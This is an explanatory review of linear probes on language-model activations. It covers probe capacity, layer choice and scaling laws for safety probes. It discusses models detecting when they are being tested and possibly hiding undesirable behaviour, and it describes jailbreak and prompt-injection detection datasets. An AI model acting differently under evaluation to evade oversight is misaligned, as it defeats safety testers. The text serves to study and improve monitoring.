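Here d is the number of weights the probe can adjust, which is the width plus one for the constant b. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignment, such as three on one line in a plane. For the four corners of a square, n is 4 and d is 3, so C is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The two labellings that a linear probe cannot produce give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels, as in the earlier example of subjects and verbs that have to match.

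Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding points one at a time. If some separating surface passes exactly through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Forcing the surface through a given point uses up one adjustable weight, so C(n, d−1) of the old labellings double, and

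C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1)

Dividing C(n, d) by 2ⁿ gives the probability that a random labelling is separable. This equals the probability of getting at most d−1 heads in n−1 tosses of a fair coin, so it is easy to calculate.

Suppose a researcher gives 5,000 examples random labels. The probability that a linear probe can separate them perfectly equals the probability that 4,999 fair coin tosses produce no more heads than a limit that depends on the model. The tosses produce 2,499.5 heads on average, with a standard deviation of about 35. For Qwen2.5-7B the limit is 3,584 heads, 31 standard deviations above the average, so fewer than one labelling in 10²⁰⁰ is inseparable. For Qwen2.5-0.5B the limit is 896 heads, 45 standard deviations below the average, so fewer than one labelling in 10⁴⁸⁰ is separable. Exactly half of all labellings are separable when there are two examples per weight,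 a ratio that *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) calls the capacity. This is about 1,800 examples for the 0.5B model and 7,200 for the 7B model.

An unpenalised logistic regression can therefore reach 100% training accuracy on the 7B model whatever the labels are, but not on the 0.5B model. Least squares, another common way to fit a linear probe, shows a milder effect. Its prediction for each training example includes a fraction of that example's own label, averaging h = d/n. The rest is noise from the other labels, so training accuracy on random labels is roughly Φ(√(h/(1−h))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With n = 5,000 examples, this rises from 68% at width d = 896 to 94% at d = 3,584, so a plot of training accuracy against model size would show a scaling trend even with random labels.

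On held-out examples both probes average 50%, because, as with shuffled labels, the training labels carry no information about the new ones.

With real labels, however, width does affect held-out accuracy and can make the larger model look worse. If the activations are normally distributed, fitting d weights to n examples by ordinary least squares adds about d/(n−d−1) times the noise variance to the squared error on new data, where noise is the part of the label that no linear probe could predict. With 5,000 examples, this factor is 0.22 at width 896 and 2.5 at width 3,584. Without a penalty on the weights, researchers could easily mistake the wider probe's shortage of labels for evidence that scale had damaged the representation.

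Cover also defined a new point as ambiguous when two surfaces that fit the training data perfectly give it different labels. The abstract of his 1965 paper states that ambiguity is likely unless the number of training examples exceeds the capacity. For separable labellings of 5,000 examples, his formulas imply that nearly every new point is ambiguous at width 3,584, compared with about 22% at width 896. The fitting procedure, especially its penalty, then determines which of the perfectly fitting surfaces is used, and this choice affects the labels of many more new points in the wider model. Ambiguity is less common with real classes because their members cluster together, which Cover's calculation leaves out.

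Real activations also fit the assumption of general position poorly. If the points lie in a subspace, its dimension replaces the width in the formula, as *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) explains. More generally, *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that points outside general position allow fewer separable labellings. Activations seldom lie exactly in a subspace, but much of their variation is often concentrated in relatively few directions, and a penalised probe can make little use of the others. Comparing raw widths therefore probably overestimates how much more such a probe can memorise in a large model than in a small one.

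### Giving each model a comparable probe

A fair comparison requires at least tuning the probe's penalty, λ, on validation data separately for each model. A single fixed λ regularises some probes more strongly than others, because its effect depends on the magnitude of the activations, which varies between models and layers. Standardising each dimension with the training set's mean and standard deviation removes part of this problem, and tuning λ on the standardised activations removes most of the rest.

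More labels also help. Wu and Wei trained their last-token probes on up to a million labels, using the L2 penalty in the logistic regression formula above. A million labels is about 279 per probe weight for Qwen2.5-7B, so a shortage of labels is not a plausible cause of the size trend they report. Studies with a few thousand labels can at least repeat the comparison at several label counts. If the gap between two models keeps changing as labels are added, it still partly reflects the size of the training set.

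The width problem doesn't arise for some pairs of models, because both have the same width. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) lists a width of 5,120 for both its 14B and 32B models, which use the Qwen2.5 architecture. A linear probe on a single layer therefore has the same number of weights for either model. The models still differ in depth, with 48 layers in the 14B and 64 in the 32B.

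For other pairs, the researcher can project every model's activations to the same number of dimensions before fitting the probe. The obvious method is principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. It needs no labels, but it may discard the direction the probe needs. In the earlier example of cooking and football, the first component would capture the topic but not the grammar. With 20 components, the accuracy of Abdelwahab and colleagues' ambition probe fell from 91% to 74%.

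A random projection handicaps the wider model, even though it ignores how the activations vary. If two classes differ along one direction by two standard deviations and the noise is equal in all directions, the AUROC is 0.92. Projecting from N dimensions to k random ones shrinks the separation by a factor of about √(k/N) but leaves the noise in each direction unchanged. Going from 3,584 dimensions to 896 therefore halves the separation, and the AUROC falls to 0.76. The 0.5B model already has 896 dimensions, so it loses nothing. Real noise is far from equal in all directions, so the actual loss will differ, but equal width does not guarantee a fair comparison. Plotting accuracy against the number of principal components is more informative than choosing one arbitrary number. If the larger model is more accurate at every number of components, extra probe weights cannot fully explain its advantage.

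A control task such as Hewitt and Liang's, run at every model size, measures memorisation directly because each word keeps its random label in the test set, unlike the random labels above. Li and Subramani ran such controls on all 25 of their models. If real and control accuracy rise together as models grow, the improvement may reflect easier memorisation, or larger models may make individual words easier to identify. Selectivity can't distinguish these two causes.

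### The best of more layers

As noted earlier, a layer chosen by its test score looks better than it is, and a deeper model offers more layers to choose from. The size of the effect depends mostly on the test set. When a probe cannot tell m positive items from n negative ones, its AUROC averages 0.5 with a standard error of

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

For 200 positive and 200 negative items this is √(401/480,000), or about 0.029.

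The best of 24 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.95 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 80 lies 2.43 above it. With no signal in any layer, the expected best AUROC is therefore 0.556 for a 24-layer model and 0.570 for an 80-layer model. Some researchers score a probe by its distance from 0.5 in either direction, which in effect doubles the number of draws. The expected best distances are then about 0.065 and 0.077, equivalent to AUROCs of 0.565 and 0.577.

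Treating layers as independent overstates this effect, because the probes share test items and each layer builds on the one before. If 80 layers varied like ten independent ones, the expected best score would be 0.544. Even if all the layers were independent, depth would give the 80-layer model an advantage of only 0.014 over the 24-layer one. That could produce a small trend in a small dataset, but not a large trend. With the 36,000 test examples that Wu and Wei used for each task, the standard error is 0.003 and the problem nearly disappears.

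If there are too few examples for a separate validation set, testing every model at the same ten relative depths at least gives each the same number of attempts. Running the shuffled-label procedure described earlier at each model size also works.

### Where the best layer lies

Always using the last layer of a language model to avoid the search is usually a poor choice. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models, including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which is not a transformer. They used 32 tasks from a benchmark of text embeddings, which are single vectors that summarise a text. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

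In four of the five vision models that Skean and colleagues examined, however, accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, rose all the way to the last layer. The exception was AIM, whose accuracy peaked in the middle layers. AIM learns by predicting patches of an image in sequence, much as a language model predicts words, and Skean and colleagues conclude that this kind of training causes the mid-depth peak. That is plausible, but five models that also differ in other ways are weak evidence for it. They also found that among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, larger models compress their middle layers more strongly, so the accuracy lost by probing the last layer instead of a middle one may vary with model size.

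In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) used more than 144,000 probes to test eight places within each layer of 15 vision and nine language models. The language models had between 1 and 12 billion parameters, and at every size the best place to probe was 50% to 70% of the way through the network. It was near 70% in Qwen3 and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3.

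Their accuracies also show how much the apparent benefit of scale depends on where the probe is applied. The table gives the difference in average accuracy, over 24 text classification tasks, between the smallest and largest models tested in each family. The residual stream is the running list of numbers to which each layer adds, and the normalised version is a rescaled copy that the MLP receives as input.

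| Family | Last layer, residual stream (points) | 60% depth, residual stream (points) | 60% depth, normalised (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 3.3 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3, 1B to 12B | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

In Llama 3, the measured benefit of scale is 3.3 points at the last layer and 5.8 at 60% depth. Moving the probe to 60% depth lowers the small model's score by 1.1 points and raises the large model's by 1.3. The larger model scores higher in all nine comparisons in the table, so the direction of the effect is fairly reliable here, but its size depends heavily on the choice of layer, which many studies make by habit.

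The normalised vector beat the last-layer residual stream in all nine language models, by 2.0 to 3.5 points. Both vectors have the same width, so extra probe weights can't explain the gain. Extra weights might explain the gain in vision models, where the best place was most often inside the MLP, just after its activation function, because vectors there are generally wider than the residual stream. Odonnat and colleagues also picked their best places using test accuracy, so they call the result an "oracle" and treat it as an upper bound.

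The last layer is not always the best one to probe in vision models, either. On Quickdraw, a set of rough sketches, intermediate layers beat the last one even in models whose late layers do best on photographs. When Odonnat and colleagues corrupted test images more severely, the best layer was earlier in the network. The best layer therefore depends on the task as well as the model, and a rule for choosing it that works for one label may fail for another.

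### A disputed scaling law for evaluation awareness

All these choices matter in a disagreement about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that knows it is being tested might hide undesirable behaviour, so safety testers need to know whether this ability grows with scale. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that it follows a power law, growing in proportion to a fixed power of model size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no such law.

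Both studies adapted a method that earlier researchers had tried on a single 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each built a mass-mean probe at every layer from 203 pairs of short prompts, with one prompt in each pair suggesting a test and the other ordinary use. Both studies scored each probe on 400 items from the Situational Awareness Dataset, averaging its output over the tokens of each prompt. They reported the layer with the best AUROC on those items and did not use separate data to choose it. Manek's test set has 200 evaluation and 200 deployment items, the same split as in the case worked out above.

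Chaudhary and colleagues describe 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Outside Qwen, they name only ten: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and GPT-OSS-20B. Of these, only Gemma 3 has more than two sizes, so most of the evidence for the trend comes from comparing different families. The paper plots a smoothed trend line but gives no fitted exponent. Prompt formatting also affected the scores, with GPT-OSS-20B reaching a much higher peak with its default chat template than with two alternatives.

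Excluding Qwen is harder to defend. Chaudhary and colleagues tested several Qwen2.5 models but left them out of the main analysis because of their "anomalous awareness patterns", which they linked to reports that Qwen had seen benchmark questions during training. Their appendix shows that awareness in Qwen did not increase with size. Contamination could explain this, but those reports concerned other benchmarks. Because they dropped Qwen after seeing results that contradicted their law, the law has much weaker support.

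Manek tested the contamination explanation in two ways. First, he gave each model the first 60% of each of 50 questions and compared its completions with the real endings. The overlap was low for all 11 models, between 0.11 and 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and Qwen did not stand out. Second, he measured how well the models predicted the benchmark's text. It was harder for every model to predict than similar items, by factors of 1.2 to 6.3, whereas memorised text should be easier. Simple memorisation therefore looks unlikely, although the comparison items partly overlapped with the benchmark and neither test can detect looser familiarity with writing about AI evaluation.

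Manek's main results are below. Depth is the position of the best layer as a fraction of all layers. The last column shows how accurately the model itself answers when asked whether each item came from an evaluation or from deployment. The column before it is a conversion explained later.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Probe accuracy implied by AUROC | Accuracy of the model's answers |
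|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.65 | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.72 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.72 | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.64 | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.69 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.67 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.69 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.61 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.56 | 0.507 |
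| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.79 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 0.64 | 0.515 |

As model size increases, AUROC both rises and falls in Qwen2.5 and only falls in Gemma 2. At these values the standard error is around 0.025, so the difference between Qwen 14B and 32B could easily be noise. The drop from Qwen 3B to 7B is about three standard errors of the difference, and the drop across Gemma 2 is more than four. Choosing the best layer can't explain these drops. It inflates scores more in models with more layers, and in Gemma 2 that is the larger model. In Qwen the 3B model has more layers than the 7B (36 against 28), but this would raise its relative score by only about 0.003 even if the layers were independent. Manek's data are therefore good evidence against a law that holds within every family.

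Manek also claims that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow. Probe scores peak close to the output in Qwen 1.5B and 3B, but almost at the input in 14B and 32B. In Gemma 2, the best layer is at a relative depth of 0.885 and 0.976 in the two smaller models and 0.304 in the 27B model. Llama 3.2 peaks near the middle at both sizes, which are too close together to show a trend. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is available from the early layers.

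The Qwen 14B result does not fit that reading. A depth of 0.021 in a 48-layer model is the first layer, and Manek took activations from the input to each layer, before attention had moved any information between tokens. He built the probe direction from the token that gives the answer, such as A or B, so at the first layer the direction can only reflect how often each letter went with each label. Projecting a prompt's tokens onto it measures which words the prompt contains, so the AUROC of 0.754 suggests that the two halves of the benchmark differ in vocabulary. If the paper's layer numbers are off by one, a single layer of attention has run, which makes an abstract representation of the whole prompt only slightly more plausible. A word-only baseline at every model size would show whether vocabulary explains the scores.

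The Gemma shift is also uncertain because it depends on the 27B model, whose best AUROC is only 0.586. If the 46 layers were independent and none carried any signal, the best layer would still score at least that well about once in 15 attempts. The peak is so close to chance that its position may be mostly luck.

Manek reports that probes generally detect the difference better than the models' answers reflect it. However, the probes are scored by AUROC and the answers by accuracy, so the two can't be compared directly. If a probe's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, its best possible accuracy is Φ(z/√2), where z is the value for which Φ(z) equals the AUROC. The table lists the accuracies this formula gives. After this conversion, the gap vanishes for Gemma 2 9B and reverses for Gemma 2 2B, whose answers were right 77% of the time, against 69% for the probe.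 Large gaps remain for Qwen 1.5B and 3B, whose answers were no better than guessing, and for Llama 3.2 1B, which gave a usable answer to only 60% of the items.

Across the 11 models, probe AUROC is almost uncorrelated with answer accuracy (about −0.09). Manek used only one wording of the question, and another might have changed the answers considerably, especially in small models that follow instructions poorly.

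The two studies also conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found no steady increase in Qwen2.5 and a peak at the second layer of the 32B model. Chaudhary and colleagues saw a similarly early peak in Gemma 3 27B, which they treated as an outlier. Manek tested none of the ten models behind the original trend. He used Gemma 2 where they used Gemma 3, and small Llama 3.2 models where they used Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. His largest model had 32 billion parameters. Chaudhary and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models with chat templates, and they scored the distance of AUROC from 0.5, so 0.3 counts as highly as 0.7. Manek describes no chat template for his probes and reported the peak AUROC itself. A direct check would run all five sizes of Gemma 3 with both scoring rules, choose the layer on separate items, and include a word-only baseline.

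## Fitting a curve of probe error against model size

Comparing two model sizes shows only which has the better probe. A curve fitted through several sizes also predicts probe error for models not used in the fit, and researchers can test that prediction by probing those models. In October 2026, Wu and Wei published such a curve for safety probes and another for the number of labels.

### Six datasets and two probe designs

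Most existing safety datasets were too easy for this purpose. Wu and Wei tested 14 public ones with a classifier whose only input was which words and word pairs a text contained, and it reached an AUROC of at least 0.70 on all of them. On seven of them, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.90 with 32 labels, which left little room for model size to affect the score.

They therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. In the truth dataset, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the version that replaces the Army with the Marine Corps is false. The sycophancy dataset turns such statements into conversations in which a user makes the claim and the assistant agrees, labeled by whether the claim is false. The policy violation dataset pairs the same content with a rule it breaks and with a rule it doesn't.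 The general harm dataset pairs a request about printing passable "twenty pound" notes with one about "stage money" notes. The jailbreak dataset places these requests inside text written to make a model comply, and the prompt injection dataset places them inside data that an AI agent reads, such as an email.

Each dataset has at least a million training examples. For truth and sycophancy, the test set uses relations that never occur in training, so a probe trained on birthplaces and political parties might have to judge statements about military service. Some word cues remain. For statements about someone's given name, a classifier that sees one statement at a time reaches an AUROC of 0.85, because the right answer is often spelled like the full name.

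Wu and Wei probed 20 base models, which have been pretrained but not trained for chat. Seven are Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B. The others are four sizes each of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, three of Ministral-3 and two of OLMo-3. They fitted every probe at ten label counts from 32 to a million, three times at each count with different random draws.

One of their two designs, the last-token probe, is a logistic regression on a single layer. The other, which they call CC++, comes from Anthropic's work on monitoring. It applies linear weights to the outputs of all layers at every token, smooths the resulting scores over neighbouring tokens and takes the highest. On Qwen2.5-7B, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and CC++ has 100,352.

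### The size law

Probe error, defined as 1 minus AUROC, is the share of positive-negative pairs that the probe ranks in the wrong order. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the same proportional reduction in error produces a smaller AUROC gain as a probe gets better. A rise from 0.80 to 0.90 is ten times as large as a rise from 0.98 to 0.99, although both halve the error. A plot of AUROC against model size can therefore seem to level off while the error is still falling at a steady proportional rate.

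On the truth dataset, with a million labels, the all-layer probe's error falls from 0.18 for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.056 for Qwen2.5-72B. Wu and Wei fit this with a power law:

E(N) = A N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the predicted error of a 1-billion-parameter model, and α sets how fast the error falls as N grows. Taking logarithms gives log E = log A − α log N, which is a straight line, so ordinary least squares on the logarithms estimates both constants. For Qwen2.5, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22, with a standard error of 0.02 on α. Every model's error is within 0.012 of the curve.

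Doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or about 0.86, so halving the error requires a model about 25 times as large.

The law can't hold below about 3.5 million parameters, where it would give an error above 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The slope also depends a little on what counts as a parameter. Wu and Wei include the tables that convert tokens into vectors, but Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving these tables out. They make up a larger share of the parameters in small models, so leaving them out would spread the models further apart on the horizontal axis and make the line somewhat flatter.

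### The label law

With only 32 labels, probes on the truth dataset do little better than chance. Wu and Wei's second formula describes how the error falls from there as the number of labels, D, increases:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

E(N) is the error given by the size law, which the probe approaches when labels are plentiful. 0.5 − E(N) is the gap between that error and chance, and the fraction is the share of this gap that remains. The fraction is 1 with no labels, one half when D equals B/√N, and approaches zero as labels accumulate. B is therefore the number of labels a probe on a 1-billion-parameter model needs to close half the gap, about 3,400 for Qwen2.5 on the truth dataset.

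For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.62 billion parameters, the size law gives E(N) = 0.096. With 10,000 labels, D√N is about 27,600, so the remaining fraction is 3,400 / (3,400 + 27,600), or about 0.11. The predicted error is 0.096 + 0.404 × 0.11, or about 0.14.

According to this formula, larger models need fewer labels. This is surprising because a wider model has more probe weights to fit and should, other things being equal, need more labels. When Wu and Wei fitted the halfway point separately for each model, it fell from about 8,200 labels at 0.5B to 240 at 72B, while the number of weights in the all-layer probe grew from 21,504 to 655,360. Presumably the two classes are so much easier to separate in the larger models that the probe needs fewer labels despite having more weights.

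The square root is the least secure part of the formula. With a single B for all sizes, the formula puts the halfway points at about 4,900 labels for the smallest model and 400 for the largest, well short of the measured range. It typically deviates from the 70 Qwen2.5 measurements by 0.030, and by 0.115 at worst. When Wu and Wei fitted the exponent on N instead of fixing it at the square root's 0.5, the all-layer probe gave values from 0.11 for Ministral-3 to 0.64 for Qwen3.5.

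The last-token probe also improves more gradually than the formula allows, so its remaining fraction becomes B^g / (B^g + (D√N)^g), where g is 0.61 for Qwen2.5. Setting g to 1 gives the original formula.

### More labels or a larger model

Suppose a team has probed Qwen2.5 models up to 7B with up to 10,000 truth labels each and wants an error of 0.13. It could collect more labels for the 7B model or switch to the 14B model. Wu and Wei measure the resources required as parameters times labels, which is roughly proportional to the computation needed to run the training examples through the model.

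| Option | Labels needed (predicted) | Parameters (billions) | Cost (parameters × labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with 7B | 14,900 | 7.62 | 113,000 |
| Move to 14B | 7,230 | 14.77 | 107,000 |

The 14B model comes out slightly cheaper, and later measurements confirmed that choice, though it was right partly by luck. The predicted margin is only 6%, and the constants that Wu and Wei publish for all seven Qwen2.5 models make the 7B model about 2% cheaper. The forecast for the 7B model was also too optimistic. It predicted an error of 0.14 at 10,000 labels, but the measured error only fell to 0.15 at about 16,000, so the advantage of moving to 14B was larger than calculated.

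A better test is their set of 45 such choices in which one option turned out to cost at least twice as much as the other. The two laws picked the cheaper option in 33 of them. A simpler rule, which moves to the next size once the current model's learning curve has flattened, picked it in 26. Two formulas adapted from research on language-model training picked it in only 17 and 20, fewer than the 22.5 expected by chance. The laws seem useful here, although many of the 45 choices share models and datasets, so they amount to fewer than 45 independent tests.

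Multiplying parameters by labels gives only a narrow measure of cost. If people have to write the labels, the 14B model looks much better because it needs half as many. If the team also has to serve the larger model to users, that expense could easily outweigh everything else.

### The forecast for the 32B model

The second case is choosing a probe design for Qwen2.5-32B. Wu and Wei fitted both laws to the five models from 0.5B to 14B and extended them to 32B. With a million truth labels, the predicted error was 0.065 for the all-layer probe and 0.077 for the last-token probe. With few labels, the last-token probe has the lower error because it learns faster. The predicted curves crossed at 9,300 labels and the measured curves at 9,100.

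That is an impressive match, and the design with the lower predicted error was the better one at every label count measured. The forecast was less accurate about the size of the difference. At a million labels, it put the all-layer probe ahead by 0.012, but the measured lead was below 0.005.

Across 200 randomly drawn combinations of model, dataset and label count, using the laws to choose a design gave the better one, or one within 0.005 of it, 82% of the time. Always switching designs at 10,000 labels did so 68% of the time.

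### How good are the predictions overall?

For the main test, Wu and Wei fitted the size law to at least the three smallest models in a family and used it to predict the error of the next size up. Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 had enough sizes for this test, which gave 72 predictions across both probe designs and all six datasets. At the largest label count, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05.

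Their main baseline is a straight line of error against log N through the two largest models in the fit, much as someone might extend the trend by eye. Its predictions came within 0.02 of the actual error in 54% of cases, but at large enough N the line predicts an error below zero.

A margin of 0.02 is also fairly generous. The measured error was 0.1 or less in 53 of the 72 cases, so a miss of 0.02 was at least a fifth of the measured error. Wu and Wei therefore ran a harder comparison, against a no-change baseline that predicts the next model will have the same error as the last one. The size law's prediction was within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for the baseline. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 8 to 39 points, so the law predicts better than the baseline, but how much better is uncertain.

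Predicting the whole learning curve is harder than predicting its end. Across all label counts, only 47% of predictions were within 0.02. A team with a few thousand labels can expect the share of predictions within 0.02 to be closer to 47% than to 72%.

The power law's advantage is clearest when extrapolating to much larger models. From the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models alone, it predicted the errors of the 32B and 72B models to within 0.02 in 68% of 22 cases, compared with 23% for the no-change baseline and 14% for a straight line of error against log N.

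However, good forecasts don't establish that the formula is the right one, because curves of different shapes can predict about equally well over short extrapolations. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes a similar exercise using language models' benchmark accuracy instead of probe error. A power law and a more flexible curve both predicted accuracy at training budgets up to 6.7 times larger, with average errors below three percentage points.

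### How much the constants vary

Probe error fell with model size in all 30 combinations of family and dataset, for both designs, but the rate varied a great deal. The table gives the constants for the all-layer probe and the increase in model size needed to halve the error at each α.

| Family and dataset | Sizes in the fit | A | α | Size increase that halves the error | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
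| Qwen2.5, truth | 7 | 0.147 | 0.216 | 25× | 3,427 |
| Qwen3.5, truth | 4 | 0.133 | 0.405 | 5.5× | 404 |
| Gemma-4, truth | 4 | 0.145 | 0.335 | 7.9× | 1,252 |
| OLMo-3, truth | 2 | 0.152 | 0.174 | 54× | 2,848 |
| Ministral-3, truth | 3 | 0.107 | 0.104 | 780× | 1,449 |
| Qwen2.5, general harm | 7 | 0.054 | 0.412 | 5.4× | 112 |
| Qwen2.5, sycophancy | 7 | 0.115 | 0.411 | 5.4× | 1,326 |
| Qwen2.5, jailbreak | 7 | 0.172 | 0.207 | 28× | 2,135 |
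| Qwen2.5, prompt injection | 7 | 0.093 | 0.189 | 39× | 111 |
| Qwen2.5, policy violation | 7 | 0.129 | 0.162 | 72× | 2,388 |

No single exponent describes how probe error changes with model size across model families and datasets. At most, the shape of the curve carries over, so a team has to probe several small models in a family before it can forecast the probe error of a large one.

Some of the differences may come from having too few sizes. OLMo-3 has only two, and a line through two points always fits perfectly, so its fit does not test the law. Wu and Wei refitted Qwen2.5 on runs of neighbouring sizes and found that short fits are unstable. α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57 with two sizes (a negative α means that error rose with size), from 0.10 to 0.28 with three, and from 0.17 to 0.25 with four. The flat Ministral-3 line is within the range that Qwen2.5 produces over a similarly narrow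 span, so the 780 in the table should not be taken literally. The steeper slopes of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 lie outside that range and probably reflect real differences.

Individual models also depart from the trend. Qwen2.5-7B needed about 6,200 labels to reach an error of 0.20 on the truth dataset, while the smaller 3B model needed only 3,100. Manek's evaluation-awareness scores, which contradicted an earlier power law, also got worse from the 3B model to the 7B. A smooth curve fitted to seven sizes can be accurate on average and still rank two adjacent sizes in the wrong order.

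The choice of layer changes the slope too. In every Qwen2.5 model, the best single layer for truth was 64% to 80% of the way through. Using the last layer instead raised the last-token probe's error by 0.084 at 0.5B but only by 0.018 at 72B. Always probing the last layer would therefore have made the curve steeper and the benefit from scale look larger.

Finally, the constants describe base models, while deployed monitors usually run on models that have had further training. Wu and Wei fitted the last-token probe to the chat versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models with up to 100,000 labels. The slope was similar, with an α of 0.30 compared with 0.27 for the base models. But the laws fitted on the base models overestimated the chat models' error in all 56 measurements, by 0.084 on average, so the base models' constants were of little use for forecasting it.

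### Vision models and the question of a limit

In vision research, curves of this kind are several years older. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, trained image models with between 5 million and 2 billion parameters. They froze each model and fitted a linear classifier on ten labelled photographs for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their law relates the resulting error to C, the computation spent on pretraining:

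E = a(C + d)^(−b) + c

The constants a and b play the same role as A and α. The constant c is the error that would remain with unlimited computation. The constant d flattens the curve when computation is small, because even a model with almost no training can always guess the most common class. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) also accounts for this flattening when fitting the error of models that match images with text.

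Zhai and colleagues' published scores show the flattening. The models below all trained on the same three billion images and for equally long, except that the largest trained 25% longer. The last column gives the factor by which the error was multiplied for each doubling of model size since the previous row.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Error with ten labels per class (%) | Factor per doubling of size |
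|---|---|---|---|
| Ti/16 | 5.5 | 47.9 | – |
| S/16 | 22 | 32.4 | 0.82 |
| B/16 | 86 | 23.2 | 0.84 |
| L/16 | 303 | 18.5 | 0.88 |
| g/14 | 1,011 | 15.7 | 0.91 |
| G/14 | 1,843 | 15.1 | 0.96 |

Each doubling helps less than the one before, whereas a pure power law would give the same factor in every row. The two largest models also divide images into smaller patches, so they differ in more than size, but the curve starts to bend well before them. Zhai and colleagues warn that their formula doesn't fit every dataset perfectly.

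Wu and Wei's size law has no counterpart to c. When they fitted formulas that allowed a lasting error, the estimate was zero for five of the six datasets and no more than 0.002 for policy violation, so their data show no sign of a limit between 0.5B and 72B. Some limit must exist if the test labels contain mistakes. If 2% of the labels in a balanced test set are wrong at random, even a perfect probe will have an error of about 0.02. This may well matter for ImageNet, since many of its photographs could reasonably carry more than one label. Extending the Qwen2.5 curve to a model of several trillion parameters would be much riskier than predicting the next size up.

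In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) found no such bend. They trained linear probes on CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, using 10, 25 or all of the labelled images per class in ImageNet and CIFAR-100. In every case, log error fell in a straight line against the log of computation among models with the same kind of training data.

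The training data probably had a large effect on how quickly these models improved with scale. When Cherti and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs by matching them to text descriptions, without a probe, OpenAI's original CLIP models improved faster (an exponent of 0.16) than their own (0.11). Their own models improved faster at finding the right image for a caption. Cherti and colleagues suspect the datasets, because the architectures were the same and the training methods similar. Training data could also explain the differences between Qwen, Gemma and Ministral, whose developers use different text.

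### Language models with only two or three sizes

Most earlier results on language models are consistent with a falling curve but cannot be used to test its shape. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to predict places and dates from Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Wu and Wei note that the probes did better on the larger models. Three sizes are enough to show whether error falls as models grow, but almost any smooth curve with two or three constants would fit them.

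McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used a probe to detect conversations, such as requests for medical advice, that could lead to serious harm. Their probe averages over a text's tokens with learned weights. They trained it on synthetic conversations and tested it on six other datasets, mostly of real text. The mean AUROC was 0.887 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.913 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.916 for Llama-3.3-70B.

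The corresponding errors are 0.113, 0.087 and 0.084. The two Llama models alone would give an α of about 0.14, within the range Wu and Wei found. But the Llama models belong to different releases and the 27B model is a Gemma model, so the similar errors at 27B and 70B could reflect either a flattening curve or a good Gemma model. The labels came from GPT-4o, and human reviewers agreed with them only about 87% of the time, so labeling errors could also hide differences between good probes.

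### What the slope might be measuring

A falling curve is evidence that the label becomes easier to decode, but it doesn't show why. Wu and Wei ran no control tasks, so they can't say how much easier memorisation became as the models grew. The omission matters least for the truth dataset, where the test relations are new to the probe. It matters more for general harm, where word cues persisted. Even after corrections, among about 520,000 pairs, those with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered those with it only in the harmless request by about 7,400.

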